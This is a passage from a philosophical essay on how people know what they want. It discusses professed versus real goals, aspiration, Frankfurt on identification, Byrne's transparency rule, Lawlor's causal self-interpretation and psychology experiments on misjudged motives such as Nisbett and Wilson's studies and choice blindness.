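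Professing a goal can also be useful even if no one pursues it. Sheila's friends are more likely to keep lending to her if she says she is looking for work, and she may sincerely believe she is looking because this helps her keep their goodwill. A goal can also show that someone belongs to a group, as when a person installs free software because that is what supporters of free software do. Some of the benefits are private. Putting "write thank-you letters" on a list can quiet the nagging thought of the letters even if the person never writes any, and "I intend to lose weight" may be little more than a hopeful prediction.

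A simple way to look for such uses is to ask what good result the person expects from pursuing the goal. If Maya answers that she would have more interesting cases, she has at least connected partnership with something she might care about. If she can say only that people like her become partners, partnership may be more of a badge.

These explanations are easy to overuse, because nearly every respectable goal improves someone's reputation. Sheila's debts give her a motive to *say* that she wants a job, but they also give her a good reason to want one, so we can't tell from them whether she does. Joe's case fits this kind of explanation even less well, since staring out of the window doesn't improve his reputation. Another possible explanation, which requires no secret motive, is that people are bad at connecting their goals with the steps that would achieve them, and feel rewarded for anything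 that resembles progress. Sitting at a desk resembles studying, so Joe can end the day satisfied with his hours there.

### Why approval moves people so little

Another proposal is that when people approve of something they have done, they become slightly more likely to do it again, because it is pleasant to live up to their picture of themselves. Effort makes them less likely to do it again. Approval alone can therefore control acts that take almost no effort, such as telling friends about a plan to learn Swahili, but the effort of studying Swahili outweighs it unless the learner also has a stronger incentive.

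This would explain why the Maya who only praises partnership can be honest and still do nothing to achieve it. Her approval is enough to make her praise partnership, but not enough to make her do the harder work of pursuing it on a Saturday.

Approval is also distinct from motivation and enjoyment in this proposal. A man may play disc golf every day and approve of it as exercise, but spend each game furious about his missed shots. Someone else approves of working in a soup kitchen but neither enjoys it nor feels moved to do it. All three versions of Maya approve of partnership. The one who works hard is also motivated, the daydreamer also enjoys the thought of it, and the third only approves of it.

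If approving of a goal motivates only easy acts, people can still use those acts to give themselves stronger incentives. The would-be student of Swahili can announce her plan, so that she will look foolish if she gives up. This could backfire if the announcement itself wins her all the admiration she was hoping for. A dieter who wouldn't resist sweets at home can choose not to buy them at the shop, where resisting takes only a moment.

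The proposal is informal, and nobody has quantified how strongly approval reinforces anything. It also has to account for people who work for years at things they approve of but don't enjoy. Its defenders can say that these people have another incentive, such as the guilt and pride that sustain what psychologists call an introjected goal, one taken over from other people. That seems plausible for the Maya who works hard. But if anything that strongly moves a person counts as more than approval, the claim that approval is weak becomes true by definition.

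### From not pursuing a goal to not wanting it

Sheila's friends may have a simpler view, which is that if she really wanted a job, she would be looking for one. Their argument seems to be this:

1. For months, Sheila has done almost nothing to find a job.
2. She believes that certain steps would help, such as sending applications, and she is able to take them.
3. Anyone who wants something is disposed to do what she believes will bring it about.
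4. If Sheila had this disposition, it would have shown itself by now.
5. So Sheila doesn't want a job.

The second premise is false more often than onlookers realise. Sheila may have no idea how to begin, or thirty rejections may have convinced her that applying is useless. People who identify desire with pleasure or attraction reject the third premise, which is the action-based theory of desire. But even someone who accepts both premises should hesitate over the fourth, because a person can be disposed to act and still not act, for many reasons.

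Weakness of will is one of them. Frankfurt describes an addict who hates his addiction and tries everything he can think of to resist it, but always ends up taking the drug. A second addict, whom Frankfurt calls a "wanton", doesn't care which of his desires moves him. Both take the drug equally often, but the first man's struggle shows that he wants to stop.

Fatigue and delay can also explain why someone neglects a goal she wants. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone may be readier to help a person she cares about if the benefit will come now instead of in a month, even though she wants it equally in both cases. Partnership is years away for Maya, so her friends should expect some neglect even if she wants it. Fatigue is easier to rule out because it passes. If she comes back rested from a three-week holiday and still doesn't open the file, her friends need another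 explanation.

Sheila may also have a competing desire. On the usual account in the Stanford entry, one desire is stronger than another if, other things being equal, the person is disposed to act on it when she believes she can satisfy either but not both. So Sheila's staying on the sofa shows at most that some other desire was stronger at the time. She may want a job very much but want even more to avoid another rejection.

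Another, more general reason to doubt the fourth premise is that even a strong desire is probably often not enough to make people do tasks like researching hospitals. People often say that a man who never looked into which hospital was best for his sick mother can't have cared much about her. But people seem to be just as bad at looking into hospitals when they are ill themselves. By the same reasoning, they must not care whether they live, yet they would run from a tiger, and might well fight one to protect their parents.

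This argument relies on everyday observation, without any figures on how people choose hospitals. But it suggests a useful method, comparing the neglected goal with something the person certainly wants. If Joe loves a band but still forgets to buy tickets until the concert has sold out, his failure to read about earnings probably reflects how he treats all such tasks. If he buys the tickets within a minute of their going on sale, his failure to open an article about his future is more suspicious.

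Inaction is evidence against a desire only to the extent that it is more likely in someone who lacks the desire than in someone who has it. The invented numbers below illustrate how much the strength of this evidence can vary.

| What Sheila does | Probability if she wants a job | Probability if she doesn't | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts off applications for a month | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Ignores a friend's offer to recommend her to an employer | 0.05 | 0.5 | 10 |

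Suppose a friend starts out thinking Sheila is as likely to want a job as not. After the month of delay, the odds that she doesn't want one are 1.5 to 1, or 60 per cent. If she then ignores the offer, they rise to 15 to 1, or about 94 per cent. Ignoring the offer is much stronger evidence than the delay because accepting would have taken almost no effort. But the calculation assumes that the two failures have no common cause apart from a lack of desire. If Sheila is depressed and has stopped answering all her messages, her silence is only weak evidence about whether she wants a job.

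The strongest evidence that someone doesn't want a goal she approves of is therefore that she works energetically at other things that are just as difficult and remote, but lets easy chances to pursue this one go by and feels relieved when an opportunity disappears. If Sheila's interest in finding work revived shortly before each request for a loan, that would be further evidence that she doesn't want a job. But a person who overspends and freezes her credit cards in a block of ice shows that she wants to stop, even if she keeps overspending. If Sheila asks a friend to sit with her while she fills in a form, that is better evidence of what she wants than another month without applications.

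### Working towards a value one doesn't yet see

Someone may also praise a goal that hardly attracts her, because she is trying to learn what is good about it. Callard (2018), in *The Problem of Self-Creation*, calls this aspiration. For example, a person hears a concert and senses that she is missing something in classical music. She takes classes and listens to the same pieces again and again, without knowing exactly what hearing them properly would be like. She doesn't always enjoy it, and sometimes pretends to, even to herself. On a given evening, she may look just like someone who praises the music because a critic told her to.

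Callard distinguishes aspiration from judging that one ought to value something. Maya might review everything she cares about and conclude that a person with her commitments ought to value partnership. This would change her opinion about what she should value, but she wouldn't yet value partnership. She would have discovered only that she isn't as she ought to be.

She could act on this discovery, as people do when they join a gym hoping they will come to like exercise. Callard calls this self-cultivation. The person at the gym already values health, and she tries to like exercise because liking it would serve her health. An aspirant can't derive her new value from her old ones this way, because she doesn't yet know exactly what the new value is.

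Callard adapts a dilemma from Galen Strawson that seems to show that no one can acquire a value like that by her own efforts. If Maya's new values follow from her old ones, she is only working out what she already cared about, as when she wants partnership because it serves her existing desire for approval. If they don't follow, they came to her by accident or from someone else, such as her parents, and she didn't bring about the change herself.

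Callard answers that people can grasp a value partly and want to grasp it better. The aspirant judges her present responses by those of the person she is trying to become, who will see the value clearly. Her current desires and glimpses of the value can be enough to cause her efforts, so nothing in the future has to cause anything in the present. Her future self only provides the standard by which those efforts succeed or fail.

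One difficulty is that Maya has many possible future selves. She may value being a partner if she becomes one, but she may come to value teaching history just as much if she leaves to do that, and in either case she could look back and approve of the path she took. Callard can say that Maya should follow the value she already glimpses, but a glimpse can be misleading. Callard accepts that an aspirant finds out for certain whether she wants the value only when she has finished aspiring. This is realistic, but it also means that someone who is told "you'll understand when you get there" can stay in a career whose value never appears.

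An aspirant still differs from someone who only repeats what she was taught. Aspirants lean heavily on teachers, mentors and parents who already love the thing in question, but with what Callard calls "ever-lessening pressure", as a child learning to ride a bicycle gradually replaces her helper's support with her own balance. If Maya is an aspirant, she should by now be able to say something about legal work that her parents never told her. If at thirty she still gives the reasons she gave at fifteen, in her mother's words, she has probably just been repeating what she was taught.

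Aspirants also feel that their own appreciation is incomplete. Callard contrasts them with medical patients, who don't need to understand their treatment as long as their doctors do. Nobody, however, can appreciate music on another person's behalf. A friend might ask Maya whether she would be content to become a partner without ever finding out what people like about it. An aspirant would feel that she had missed the point, while someone who only repeats her parents' opinion may not see that there is anything left to find out.

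In the first few months, these signs may be too faint to tell the two apart. Callard's account fits some goals better than others. A junior lawyer can gradually learn to see what makes an argument elegant or a settlement fair, as a listener learns to hear a fugue. The title of partner may have no value that takes so long to appreciate. Maya may be an aspirant when it comes to law but only be repeating what she heard at home about partnership.

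### Making an acquired desire one's own

Suppose that Maya does want partnership, and that she wants it because her parents taught her to. She could have learned to want it the way a child learns to want its mother's presence for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the child need not be aware that its mother's presence tends to bring food and dry clothes. Similarly, if Maya's parents were warmest when they talked about her future as a partner, she might have come to want partnership itself without ever thinking of it as a way to please them. Her desire would be as real as the child's.

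Frankfurt thinks that a second-order volition can make a desire a person's own in a stricter sense than merely having it. The addict who struggles against his craving identifies with his desire to refrain, and so makes that desire "more truly his own". Frankfurt also imagines a willing addict, who is delighted with his addiction and would try to restore the craving if it faded. Physical dependence would make him take the drug whether he approved or not. But as Scanlon explains, Frankfurt still holds him responsible, because he acts from a desire that he wants to act on.

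In a variation closer to Maya's upbringing, someone else deliberately made the willing addict an addict. Frankfurt thinks that this person and the addict may both be fully responsible for the addict's taking the drug. He compares them to two people who flick different switches for the same light at the same moment, when either switch would have turned it on. If this is right, Maya's ambition could be fully hers even though her parents set out to produce it. She would need to want it to move her, and perhaps to be ready to revive it if it weakened.

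But Maya's approval of the ambition may come from her parents too, since parents who teach a child to want partnership will usually also teach her to admire ambitious people. If her first-order desire needs her endorsement to be hers, that endorsement might seem to need a further one, and so on without end. Frankfurt accepts that such a series has no theoretical limit, but he thinks it can stop at a point that isn't arbitrary. When someone identifies with a desire decisively, without reservation or conflict, she has no further question to settle at any higher level.

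This may stop the regress, but being decisive about a desire is poor evidence of having formed it independently, because a very thorough upbringing might also leave someone with no reservations. Frankfurt also allows that people can form second-order volitions capriciously, without considering what is at stake. Maya could therefore meet his condition without ever having asked herself whether partnership was worth wanting.

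The philosopher Jean Hampton looked for a person's own goals in what they want apart from social pressure. Callard quotes her example of an investment banker who had wanted to be a clown as a teenager. His parents discouraged him, so he went to MIT, worked in computing, took a business degree and got a well-paid job on Wall Street. One day he realised that if he stayed, he would near death without ever having gone to clown school, so he resigned and enrolled. Hampton describes him as having "reclaimed himself".

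The banker was lucky to have an earlier wish, to be a clown, that he could go back to. If Maya tries to set aside her parents' influence, she may find that she hadn't yet formed any wishes about a career. Callard objects that Hampton's account assumes a real self that already knows what it wants. On Callard's account, a person's wants can still be forming, and other people can help form them without taking over the work.

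This seems to fit Maya better. It doesn't require her to have thought of partnership herself, or to stop caring what her parents think. But she would have to find out what a partner's life is like, and her desire would have to be able to change if that life turned out to be bad. A woman who got the idea from her mother at fifteen and has tested it this way for twenty years has a better claim to call the desire her own than one who thought of it herself and never examined it again.

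## How people know what they want

To test an ambition this way, Maya has to be able to tell whether she has it. This is rarely difficult with simple wants. In *Knowing What I Want*, Alex Byrne describes an office worker, Jim, who believes that he wants a cup of tea. Other people would normally take his word for it, and he will confirm it by drinking the tea and looking satisfied. If Jim said that he wanted to run the paper company he works for, Byrne thinks it would be quite normal to ask whether he really did. Maya's claim is much more like this one than the claim about tea.

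In Byrne's terms, people have "peculiar access" to their own minds if they can find out about them in a way that doesn't work for anyone else's, and "privileged access" if their conclusions are more likely to amount to knowledge. People can have one without the other. For example, they have their own way of telling whether they are anxious or depressed, but they aren't especially good at it. Maya could be in the same position about her career, with evidence that her friends can't get but a worse record than theirs at interpreting it.

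### Knowing without discovering

Some philosophers deny that people normally discover their desires. Charles Taylor, whose view Lawlor summarises, holds that people's understanding of their emotions partly determines what those emotions are. For example, an ashamed man may say that he wants his pride back, and he couldn't want quite that without some understanding of shame and dignity. Because desires are tied to emotions in this way, interpreting oneself as wanting something can help create the desire.

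If Taylor is right, Maya's "I want to be a partner" is unlikely to be simply false, as long as she sincerely sees herself that way. But he does not think people can change what they feel just by relabelling it. They also have to both think and feel that the description is right. So Maya's words could still be false if she has only learned to say them about herself. It is hard to see how she could tell, because after years of giving the same answer, it might feel right only because it is familiar.

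Sydney Shoemaker thinks that a rational person who has a desire and understands what desires are thereby knows that she has it. Someone who wants a thing will say yes to "Shall I give you this?", and if she understands the word "want", she will also say yes to "Do you want this?" If he is right, a rational Maya could not want partnership without knowing it. His view does much less to rule out the opposite mistake, believing that she wants partnership when she doesn't. Without the desire, she might still say yes to "Shall I make you a partner?" because she thinks she ought to accept.

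Shoemaker himself once doubted that such a test would work for desires, because people's desires so often differ from their judgments of what is desirable. Lawlor objects that with difficult questions, rationality and a grasp of the concept aren't enough to tell people what they want. Katherine is the mother who hears "have another" beside her son's crib. If someone could offer her a second child on the spot, she would have to attend to what she imagined and felt on hearing the offer before she knew her answer.

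Richard Moran argues that people ordinarily know their attitudes by making up their minds. Someone who wonders whether she fears unemployment considers whether it should be feared, and her answer settles whether she fears it. Maya would likewise consider whether partnership is worth wanting. If her desires respond to her reasons, concluding that it is worth wanting forms or renews the desire, so "I want this" is true when she says it. On this view, a person who doesn't know what she wants has usually not yet decided. Moran accepts that someone may learn of a desire in another way, such as from a therapist, but he thinks she is then estranged from it.

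Moran's account allows that "I want it" can be false. Maya may judge partnership worth wanting and still not want it, which Moran would have to treat as a breakdown in Maya's rationality. Webber (2016), in *Knowing One's Own Desires*, replies that such cases are too common to be treated as breakdowns. For example, a man can decide that it would be better to cycle to work and still want to drive. Moran later conceded that an activity's disgusting character can be what makes it alluring, and that the person may still acknowledge the desire as his own.

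Webber considers whether "worth wanting" could mean "attractive to me" instead of "good". This fits the cases better, but Maya would then have to know some of her desires before she could deliberate. She can't weigh more responsibility against fewer free evenings unless she knows how much she wants the responsibility and the evenings. Deliberation can then add to what she knows about her desires, but it can't be her only source of that knowledge.

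Ashwell (2012), in *Deep, dark…or transparent?*, argues that people often know about desires they don't endorse. For example, she knows that she wants to watch another episode of a crime drama when she should be working, although she sees no value in watching it. She feels guilty about the desire, so it doesn't feel like somebody else's. If she knows about this desire in some way other than by seeing value in what she wants, she may know about her other desires in that way too.

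### From "this is desirable" to "I want this"

Byrne keeps Moran's idea that people consider the thing wanted instead of their own minds, but he treats the result as a discovery. He starts from a remark by Gareth Evans about belief. When someone is asked whether she thinks there will be a third world war, she considers armies and alliances, not her own mind. Byrne extends this method, called transparency, to desire.

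Byrne states the method for belief as a rule:

If *p*, believe that you believe that *p*.

A person who infers "I believe that *p*" from *p* always reaches a true conclusion, even if *p* is false, because she can reason from *p* only if she already believes it. The inference may still look reckless, because many things are true without anyone believing them. The method works only in one's own case. Inferring "my colleague believes that *p*" from *p* would be unreliable, because any given colleague is unaware of most facts.

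For desire, Byrne first tries "If doing something is the best option, believe that you want to do it". He rejects this because of two evenings out. On one of them he would enjoy either a sushi bar or an Indian restaurant, but slightly prefers the Indian. He knows that he also wants sushi, although sushi isn't the best option. On the other evening he dislikes both cuisines and his companion as well, but the companion would be offended if he stayed at home, and would refuse to publish his poetry. Dinner is the best option, and he doesn't want to go. So Byrne replaces "best" with "desirable":

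If doing something is a desirable option, believe that you want to do it.

"Desirable" here has its dictionary sense of pleasant, choice or excellent. If it meant "desired", the rule would be circular. Byrne points out that people rarely consult their desires when they assess an option. For example, someone deciding whether to join a discussion wonders whether the others will admire her remarks or whether she will embarrass herself, rather than whether she wants to join.

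Unlike the rule for belief, this one can produce false conclusions. In Byrne's example, a man lies miserably on his sofa. He knows that a bike ride by the river would cheer him up, but he doesn't want to go. Byrne replies that such cases are unusual. People mostly want what they believe to be desirable, whether or not it is, so the rule generally leads to true beliefs.

He adds that, in any case, the man on the sofa doesn't wrongly conclude that he wants to cycle, because people don't always apply the rule. They don't apply it when they intend to do something incompatible with the desirable option and regard that alternative as neither desirable nor better overall. The man intends to stay where he is even though he sees almost nothing to be said for it, which he wouldn't do if he wanted to cycle.

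Byrne also argues that an advantage of the method is that it requires only the ability to reason about the world, with no inner sense for detecting desires. If people knew their beliefs and their sensations through separate faculties, one might expect to find someone who could report her beliefs normally but had to infer that her shin itched from noticing that she was scratching it. No such people seem to exist. Byrne's later book, *Transparency and Self-Knowledge*, applies the same approach to perception, emotion, memory and much else, according to a review, *Eyes Directed Outward* (2020).

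### When other people supplied the judgment

When Maya weighed the merits of partnership and told her friend that she wanted it, she was in effect applying this rule. If she took her judgment from her parents and has no matching desire, her conclusion is false even though she followed the rule correctly. The rule did not require her to check where the judgment came from.

In Ashwell's example, her dentist tells her that flossing is desirable, and she believes it, but she may still have no desire to floss. She grants that people often come to want what others tell them is valuable. But when they don't, they often know that they don't, and Byrne has to explain how they know this.

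Ashwell argues that Byrne's exception for the man on the sofa doesn't explain enough. Someone may appreciate the comfort of staying on a sofa and still know that she doesn't want to exercise. Ashwell herself thinks that having children in a loving home would be valuable but has no desire to have any, and she doesn't consider the childless life she intends to lead undesirable. The same could be true of the Maya who only praises partnership. If she is fond of her present job and her free evenings, the exception doesn't prevent her from applying the rule and wrongly concluding that she wants partnership. Ashwell also suspects that Byrne has the order backwards in cases like the sofa, because people often decide to stay put only after noticing that they don't want to get up.

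Byrne's best reply is that judging an option desirable takes more than seeing attractive features in it. *Introspection, transparency, and desire* (Roche 2023) quotes his later answer to Ashwell that cycling may have many attractive features and still seem unappealing overall because it will be tiring. Similarly, Maya may be reciting the merits of partnership without judging it desirable on the whole. Her parents may have convinced her only that it is respectable and secure, which falls well short of "pleasant" or "choice". If she asked whether a partner's life, with its Sunday phone calls, would be pleasant and excellent, she might hesitate, and the rule would no longer lead her to conclude that she wants it.

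This answer works well for people who have confused approving of a goal with finding it desirable. It doesn't help if Maya's parents taught her that partners lead delightful lives and she believes that too. Roche notes that Byrne's answer leaves out people who judge an option desirable, all things considered, but still don't want it.

Byrne can say that a method may give knowledge even if it sometimes fails. Roche offers a reason to expect this method to succeed most of the time, since the same interests usually shape both a person's judgments and her desires. For example, his interest in personal identity makes him want to watch the television series *Severance* and judge that watching it is desirable. But a judgment that Maya took from her parents may have little to do with her own interests, so this reason is weakest for the goals that people have doubts about.

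Suppose Maya judges 100 options desirable, 80 from her own experience and 20 because other people told her so. She wants 76 of the 80, but only 8 of the 20. If she assumes that she wants whatever she judges desirable, she is right about 84 of the 100 options, but about only 40 per cent of those she judged desirable on other people's word.

Roche thinks people can also set the transparency method aside when they have evidence against its result. In his example, Sinclair has decided to give up smoking and doesn't judge a cigarette desirable. But he keeps picturing cigarettes and hears "I need a cigarette" in his head, so he infers that he wants one, though Roche adds that it may be only an urge. Maya could likewise overrule "I want it" if she noticed how little partnership occupied her. That seems sensible, but it means she relies on the evidence rather than the rule in the difficult cases.

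### How things look to someone who wants them

Ashwell suggests that defenders of transparency should replace judgments of value with appearances of value. Another glass of wine may look attractive to someone who believes that she shouldn't have it, and she knows from how it looks that she wants it. Flossing doesn't look attractive to Ashwell, however firmly she believes her dentist. She suspects that desires cause things to look valuable, which is why people can learn what they want from how things look to them. Her proposal doesn't require the appearance to be the desire itself, as Oddie's theory does.

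Webber finds a similar idea in Jean-Paul Sartre. Someone who wants to get to work on time hears the alarm clock as a demand, not just a noise. To find out whether he wants to change jobs, a person can ask whether his commute seems arduous and whether a day with his colleagues seems inviting. Maya can ask the same about the ordinary parts of a partner's week, such as budget meetings. This is a better test for her than Byrne's rule, because her parents' opinion may have determined what she believes about partnership without making those meetings seem any more inviting.

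Ashwell admits that her proposal gives up the economy that made transparency appealing, since it requires people to have some capacity for things to appear valuable to them. *Knowing Our Desires* raises further problems for it. If something looks attractive to a person, that may show that she likes it, but not that she is motivated to get it. Also, at about two and a half, children recognise that people want different things, before they make similar distinctions about belief. If they learned about their own desires from whether objects looked desirable, we might expect them to assume that everybody wanted the same things. The paper concludes that we have to "keep one eye on ourselves" as well as on the object. Shimamura (2021), in *The Transparency of Desire as Motivation*, argues that the proposals of Moran, Byrne and Ashwell all fail, either because they don't explain people's authority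 about their own desires or because they aren't really outward-looking.

### Katherine and the second child

Lawlor thinks that people often find out what they want by looking for the causes of what goes on in their minds, which she calls causal self-interpretation. Katherine begins this process when the words "have another" take her by surprise. She then notices that she lingers over the memory of how a newborn feels in her arms while she puts away clothes her son has outgrown, and that she feels something that could be envy when an acquaintance says she is pregnant.

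None of this settles the matter, since she has been wistful for months about her son growing up. So she tries out an answer, "I think I want another", and waits to see whether she resists it. She may feel at ease, or she may think, "No, that's not it".

If she is still unsure, she can explore her thoughts more actively by asking herself why she keeps thinking about having a second child, replaying the scenes that hold her attention, and filling in their details. She might imagine a baby crying at night and discover that she enjoys dwelling even on that. Or she might notice that the child she imagines is always just like her son, which would suggest that she wants to relive his childhood more than she wants a second child.

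Katherine can also act for a while as if her provisional answer were true, for example by keeping the old baby clothes. If the answer is right, the desire usually explains why her mind has been so full of these scenes, and accepting it usually changes what she imagines next. She begins to feel hope or excitement, and to think about how they might do it instead of whether she wants it.

Lawlor stresses that the inference is about causes. Katherine asks what makes her keep picturing a newborn, not what would make it reasonable to picture one. Lawlor tentatively suggests that this works because desires compete for a person's limited attention, and a desire that produces vivid, coherent images has a better chance of influencing what she decides to do.

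None of these signs is proof, and Lawlor warns that an answer someone can live with may still be wrong. One reason is that discomfort makes some people cling to their first answer. Another is that living with an answer for a time is part of the method, so having lived with it so far can't show that it is right. Refusing to answer is unstable too, because if Katherine never decides, she will feel pressure to explain her inaction, perhaps by saying that she wanted a child "but not enough".

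If Maya decided at fifteen what she wanted and has clung to that answer ever since, her years of living by it show only that she can organise a life around it. She might have done that just as well if the answer were false.

### Inference, interpretation and pleasure

Quassim Cassam defends Lawlor's approach in *What Do You Really Want?*, an essay for The Philosophers' Magazine. He argues that accounts like Moran's describe an imaginary creature, *homo philosophicus*, whose reasons determine all its desires. A real person whose doctor has told him to drink less has good reason not to want a gin and tonic but wants one anyway, and he won't find out that he wants it by considering what he ought to want.

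Strong feelings can also be evidence of what someone wants. Cassam recalls Proust's narrator, Marcel, who believes that he no longer loves Albertine until he hears that she has left. His anguish shows him that he was wrong, but only because he understands what causes it. Cassam thinks that even someone ordering a gin and tonic infers what they want from an imagined taste or a memory of last night's drink, but so quickly that they barely notice. People can always misread such evidence, and Katherine's could turn out to be evidence of something other than a wish for a child.

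Peter Carruthers has an even more general view of this kind. As Roche describes it, people know their own attitudes through the same ability they use to interpret other people, although they have more direct access to sensory states such as mental images. If so, when Maya hears "I want to be a partner" in her head, she is in much the same position as someone who overhears the remark. She knows which words occurred to her, but she has to interpret whether they express a desire, rehearse an interview answer or repeat something her mother says. Her advantage over her friends is that she can also interpret what she says to herself, which they can't hear.

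Eric Marcus, in *Knowing what you Want*, thinks that inference misses what is distinctive about wanting. He imagines Issa, who is hungry but can't tell what for. Her roommate Rudy says it must be ice cream, because she is always happy when she has it and regrets eating anything else. Issa trusts him and goes to the freezer. She may now know what she wants, but she is acting on Rudy's advice, and the thought of ice cream doesn't yet attract her. On another night she wakes up craving ice cream and goes straight to the kitchen. This time she needs no evidence, because she knows what she wants in wanting it.

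The same could happen if Issa inferred her desire from her own mental images, so Marcus thinks causal self-interpretation can lead someone back to a desire she had lost touch with, but once she feels its pull she no longer needs the inference. Lawlor could accept much of this, since she doesn't claim that people use inference to learn of every want. Katherine's growing excitement looks like an example of someone getting back in touch with a desire this way.

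Marcus discusses desires that involve the prospect of pleasure, and his account partly resembles the hedonic theory of desire. To want ice cream in this sense is to take pleasure in imagining eating it, a pleasure that is a kind of shadow of the pleasure of eating it. A person knows what she wants if the thing she pursues gives her the pleasure she anticipated. A man may pursue marriage to a film star and realise only later that he had wanted to marry the girl next door all along.

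In Marcus's view, a person can be wrong about what she wants just because she has seen too little of the world, but to be wrong about what she believes, she has to be repressing or avoiding something. This makes mistakes about careers easy to understand. Someone best suited to poetry may pursue philosophy because he imagined his own reactions wrongly. Maya's picture of a partner's life may come mostly from her parents, who were never partners, so she could look forward to it with real pleasure and still be wrong about wanting it.

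One drawback is that whether Maya wants partnership now would depend on how she reacts to it years later. If she longed for it for a decade and then found it dull, many people would say she had wanted it and was disappointed. Marcus recognises this way of talking but considers it secondary. He also allows that some wants have nothing to do with pleasure. When he measures the breakfast bacon with a ruler because he wants to divide it fairly between his children, he knows he wants this just by knowing what he judges to be fair. If partnership is this sort of want for Maya, she can tell whether she wants it from her own judgment, and the absence of any thrill isn't evidence either way.

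### Two methods applied to Maya

Using Byrne's method, Maya needs only a few minutes to work out whether she wants to be a partner. She weighs the merits of partnership against the long hours and the worry about finding clients. Partnership still seems a desirable option on balance, and she intends nothing that conflicts with it, so she concludes that she does want it.

Using Lawlor's method, Maya might need several weeks to work out what she wants. Suppose she notices that when she pictures her promotion, she is nearly always on the phone to her mother. The scene is vivid until the call ends, but her mind wanders when she tries to continue it into the following Monday. She also often replays a hearing in which she questioned a witness well, although nobody praised her for it. "I want my mother to be proud of me" explains the phone call better than "I want to be a partner", which doesn't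 explain the hearing at all. As with Katherine and her son's childhood, the evidence suggests that Maya wants something a little different from what she first said.

The two results are compatible. Maya may want partnership as a means to her mother's pride, in which case the answer she got from Byrne's rule was true. But she would have got the same answer if she had wanted partnership for its own sake. The table compares the methods for the three versions of Maya.

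| | Byrne's rule | Lawlor's causal self-interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Works hard without pleasure | "I want it" | Depends on what fills her mind; scenes of being passed over suggest that she wants not to fail |
| Daydreams but does little | "I want it", unless the hours make it seem undesirable overall | "I want it", unless a wish to escape her present life explains the daydreams better |
| Praises it, neither acts nor feels | "I want it", unless she sees nothing good in staying as she is | Probably "I don't want it", since she has almost no images or feelings to explain |

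If Maya confidently answers yes when she applies the rule but notices little or nothing over several weeks, the most likely explanation is that she learned her judgment from others and never acquired the desire. But Lawlor's method can mislead her too. The phone call may come to mind so often only because she rings her mother every evening, and a settled desire may produce few images. The method also requires her to identify the causes of her own thoughts accurately, and experiments on self-explanation give some reason to doubt that she can.

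Maya could reduce both risks by basing her judgment and her imagination on direct experience. If she covered a partner's role for two months while the partner was on leave, she would no longer have to rely on her parents' account of it. She could ask again whether the work was desirable, and notice whether she was sorry to hand it back.

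## Experiments on mistakes about one's own motives

Maya also has to explain the evidence she gathers. If she covers for a partner and is sorry to hand the work back, she may think she enjoyed the responsibility when she really liked having an assistant. Psychologists have found that people often misidentify the causes of their own choices and feelings. But most of these experiments test whether people know why they chose something, and a person can be wrong about why she wants something and still want it.

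### Explaining a choice

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position might have affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it, and some seemed to find the question strange.

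In another experiment, 81 male students memorised pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon". When the researchers later asked for the name of a detergent, students who had learned that pair were more likely to say "Tide". Across eight such pairs, learning the words raised the average frequency of the expected answer from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students could remember the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. Their mothers may well have used it, but that doesn't explain why learning the words made the students more likely to say "Tide".

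Nisbett and Wilson think that people usually explain their choices by working out what would plausibly cause such a choice, rather than by observing the actual cause. An experiment by Nisbett and Bellows supports this. Participants read a file about a woman and judged her on four qualities. The researchers varied the file's contents to measure how much each of five facts affected the judgments. Participants then said how much each fact had influenced them, and outsiders who had never seen the file guessed how much such facts would influence their own judgments. In the table, a correlation of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

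| Judgment | Participants' explanations compared with actual effects | Participants' explanations compared with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| How sympathetic she would be | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| How flexible she would be | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How intelligent she was | 0.94 | 0.99 |

For three of the four judgments, participants' explanations were almost unrelated to what had influenced them, but closely matched the outsiders' guesses. Participants were right about the fourth, intelligence, but so were the outsiders, presumably because everyone knows what is supposed to make a person seem intelligent. Critics have objected to the statistical tests in this work, and a reanalysis of the same experiment found evidence that participants had some access to their own reasons.

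People also have standard reasons for wanting to be a partner, such as the income and the more interesting cases. Maya may be right if she gives these reasons, but a stranger could have listed the same ones. Nisbett and Wilson expect explanations to become more stereotyped over time, because people forget what was present when they chose. This is a problem for Maya, who settled on her career at fifteen.

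The experiments have limits, several of which Nisbett and Wilson acknowledge. They looked for situations in which people would be wrong, although most of their own predictions about what would influence people were also wrong. The shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. Some participants may also have been right that something else mattered more, since the hidden influence was often only one of several causes.

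The shoppers were wrong about why they thought the right-hand stockings were the best, but nothing in the experiment suggests that they didn't think so. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know more about their own emotions, evaluations and plans than observers do. If the same is true of Maya, she could know better than her friends whether partnership attracts her but be no better than they are at explaining why.

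Some of the research they review suggests that concession was too generous. In one experiment, people with a fear of snakes watched slides while listening to what they believed was their own heartbeat. The heartbeat sped up when a slide announced an electric shock but not when they saw a snake. Afterwards, they went closer to a live boa constrictor than people who knew the sounds were meaningless did. But their answers about how frightened they were of snakes showed no sign of a change.

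Nisbett and Wilson found the same pattern in most of the similar experiments they could locate. Two published papers reported the correlation between what people said about their motivation and how they behaved, and it was about zero in both. Three other researchers who still had their data reported the same. This lack of correlation is closer to a mistake about the motive itself. If ambition works like fear of snakes, Maya could sincerely report a strong ambition that has little to do with how she acts. But these experiments produced small, temporary changes and often compared one answer on a scale with one action, both rough measures. They are weaker evidence about a desire that someone has had years to observe in herself.

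### Defending a choice one did not make

The stocking survey can show that position influenced the group, but not which shoppers it influenced. *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2005) describes a way to catch individuals giving a false explanation. The experimenters showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women and asked which woman in each pair was more attractive. On three trials, they used a card trick to hand over the photograph the participant had just rejected, then asked why the participant had chosen it.

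Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 switches at the time, or 13 per cent. Counting reports made afterwards raises the figure to at most 26 per cent. Participants noticed switches somewhat more often when they had unlimited time to choose, but no more often when the two women looked less alike. The researchers call this failure "choice blindness".

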